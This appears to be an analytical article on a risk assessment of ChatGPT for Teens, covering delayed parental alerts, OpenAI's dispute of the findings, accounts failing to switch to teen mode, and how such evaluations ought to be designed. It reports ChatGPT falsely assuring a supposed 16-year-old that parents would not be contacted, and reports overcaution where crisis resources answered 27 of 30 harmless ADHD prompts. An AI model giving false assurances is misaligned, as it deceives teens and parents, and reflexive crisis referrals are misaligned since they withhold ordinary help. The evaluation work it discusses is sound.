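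In the longer tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after it, within an hour of testing on those subjects. Psychiatrists thought nearly 800 prompts warranted a crisis resource, though a parent needs one timely warning, not several hundred. More worryingly, neither of the later alerts was followed by another as conversations on the same subjects continued. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

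OpenAI disputes the findings. In a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make them inaccurate. It had told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical fault may have delayed some messages.

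The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours. Tom Siegel, its executive director, replied through KJZZ that several had been linked for longer and still produced nothing. Before testing, the institute had also confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after seeing the draft.

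OpenAI's objection has some merit. An account that has existed for weeks has usually been linked for weeks too, so the four alerts fit OpenAI's explanation about as well as the institute's theory about account history. Only the accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish the two explanations, and neither side has said how many there were. Those accounts do suggest that alerts are unreliable, but they don't show why.

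The objection also concerns only the alerts, not the missing hotline numbers, the role play, the homework or the friendly talk. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, a parent who links the accounts out of immediate fear for a child's safety gets no alerts for the first three hours. Before the help page changed, parents had no way of knowing about this delay.

ChatGPT assured a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the teen's parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. This would be a problem even if the alerts worked perfectly. ChatGPT itself may send nothing, but OpenAI might, and a teen would hardly notice the difference. The assurance breaks the commitment to be open with teens, and this false promise of secrecy would do the most to make them distrust such machines later.

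Both sides have interests in the dispute. The OpenAI Foundation funds part of the Youth AI Safety Institute's work, according to Engadget. Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media as a whole takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it rates. OpenAI's money would be a reason to suspect the institute of leniency, but an unacceptable rating does not look lenient. Money from OpenAI's competitors could make the institute harsher. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

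### Saying "I'm 13" on an adult's account

All these protections depend on OpenAI putting the user in the teen mode. The testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about locker combinations, summer camp, puberty and middle-school homework. In some chats they said they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen mode, and ChatGPT never asked anyone to verify their age.

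In some replies, ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13, but the age it worked out in conversation didn't change the account's settings. A child could tell ChatGPT her real age and still use the adult version, and a parent who saw it mention the child's age might reasonably assume that the protections were on.

A few accounts over one week can't show how often the prediction system fails, and a longer history might have changed its estimate. But OpenAI had promised to use the under-18 version whenever it was unsure or had too little information. A week-old account whose owner claims to be 19 and then says she is 13 should count as doubtful.

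Switching an account to the teen rules whenever someone types "I'm 13" would also affect novelists and people quoting their children. ChatGPT could ask first, and it could also apply the teen rules to that conversation without waiting for the age-prediction system. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI can set those rules for a single conversation, so an adult whom ChatGPT misunderstood would lose very little.

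### Comparing the same request from a minor and an adult

The institute compared ChatGPT's behavior on two dates and with teens of two ages. It used the accounts registered to 19-year-olds for a different purpose and with different prompts, so its figures don't show how differently ChatGPT treats a teen and an adult who make the same request. Measuring that would require sending identical requests from both kinds of account at about the same time, which would also keep changes to the model between rounds from affecting the comparison.

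OpenAI has begun to publish its own evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. The evaluations use deliberately difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They can show how a model answers a hard request, but not whether the rest of the product works. The model's score would be the same if an alert never reached a parent or an account was in the wrong mode. Constantin criticises OpenAI for publishing no safety data for individual features, without which nobody outside the company can check what it promised in August.

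A fair test also needs harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would do very well on a list of dangerous ones. The closest the institute came to this was 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which its psychiatrists thought needed a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of them. That does no immediate harm, but a teen who gets emergency advice whenever she asks about losing concentration may stop reading it before she needs it.
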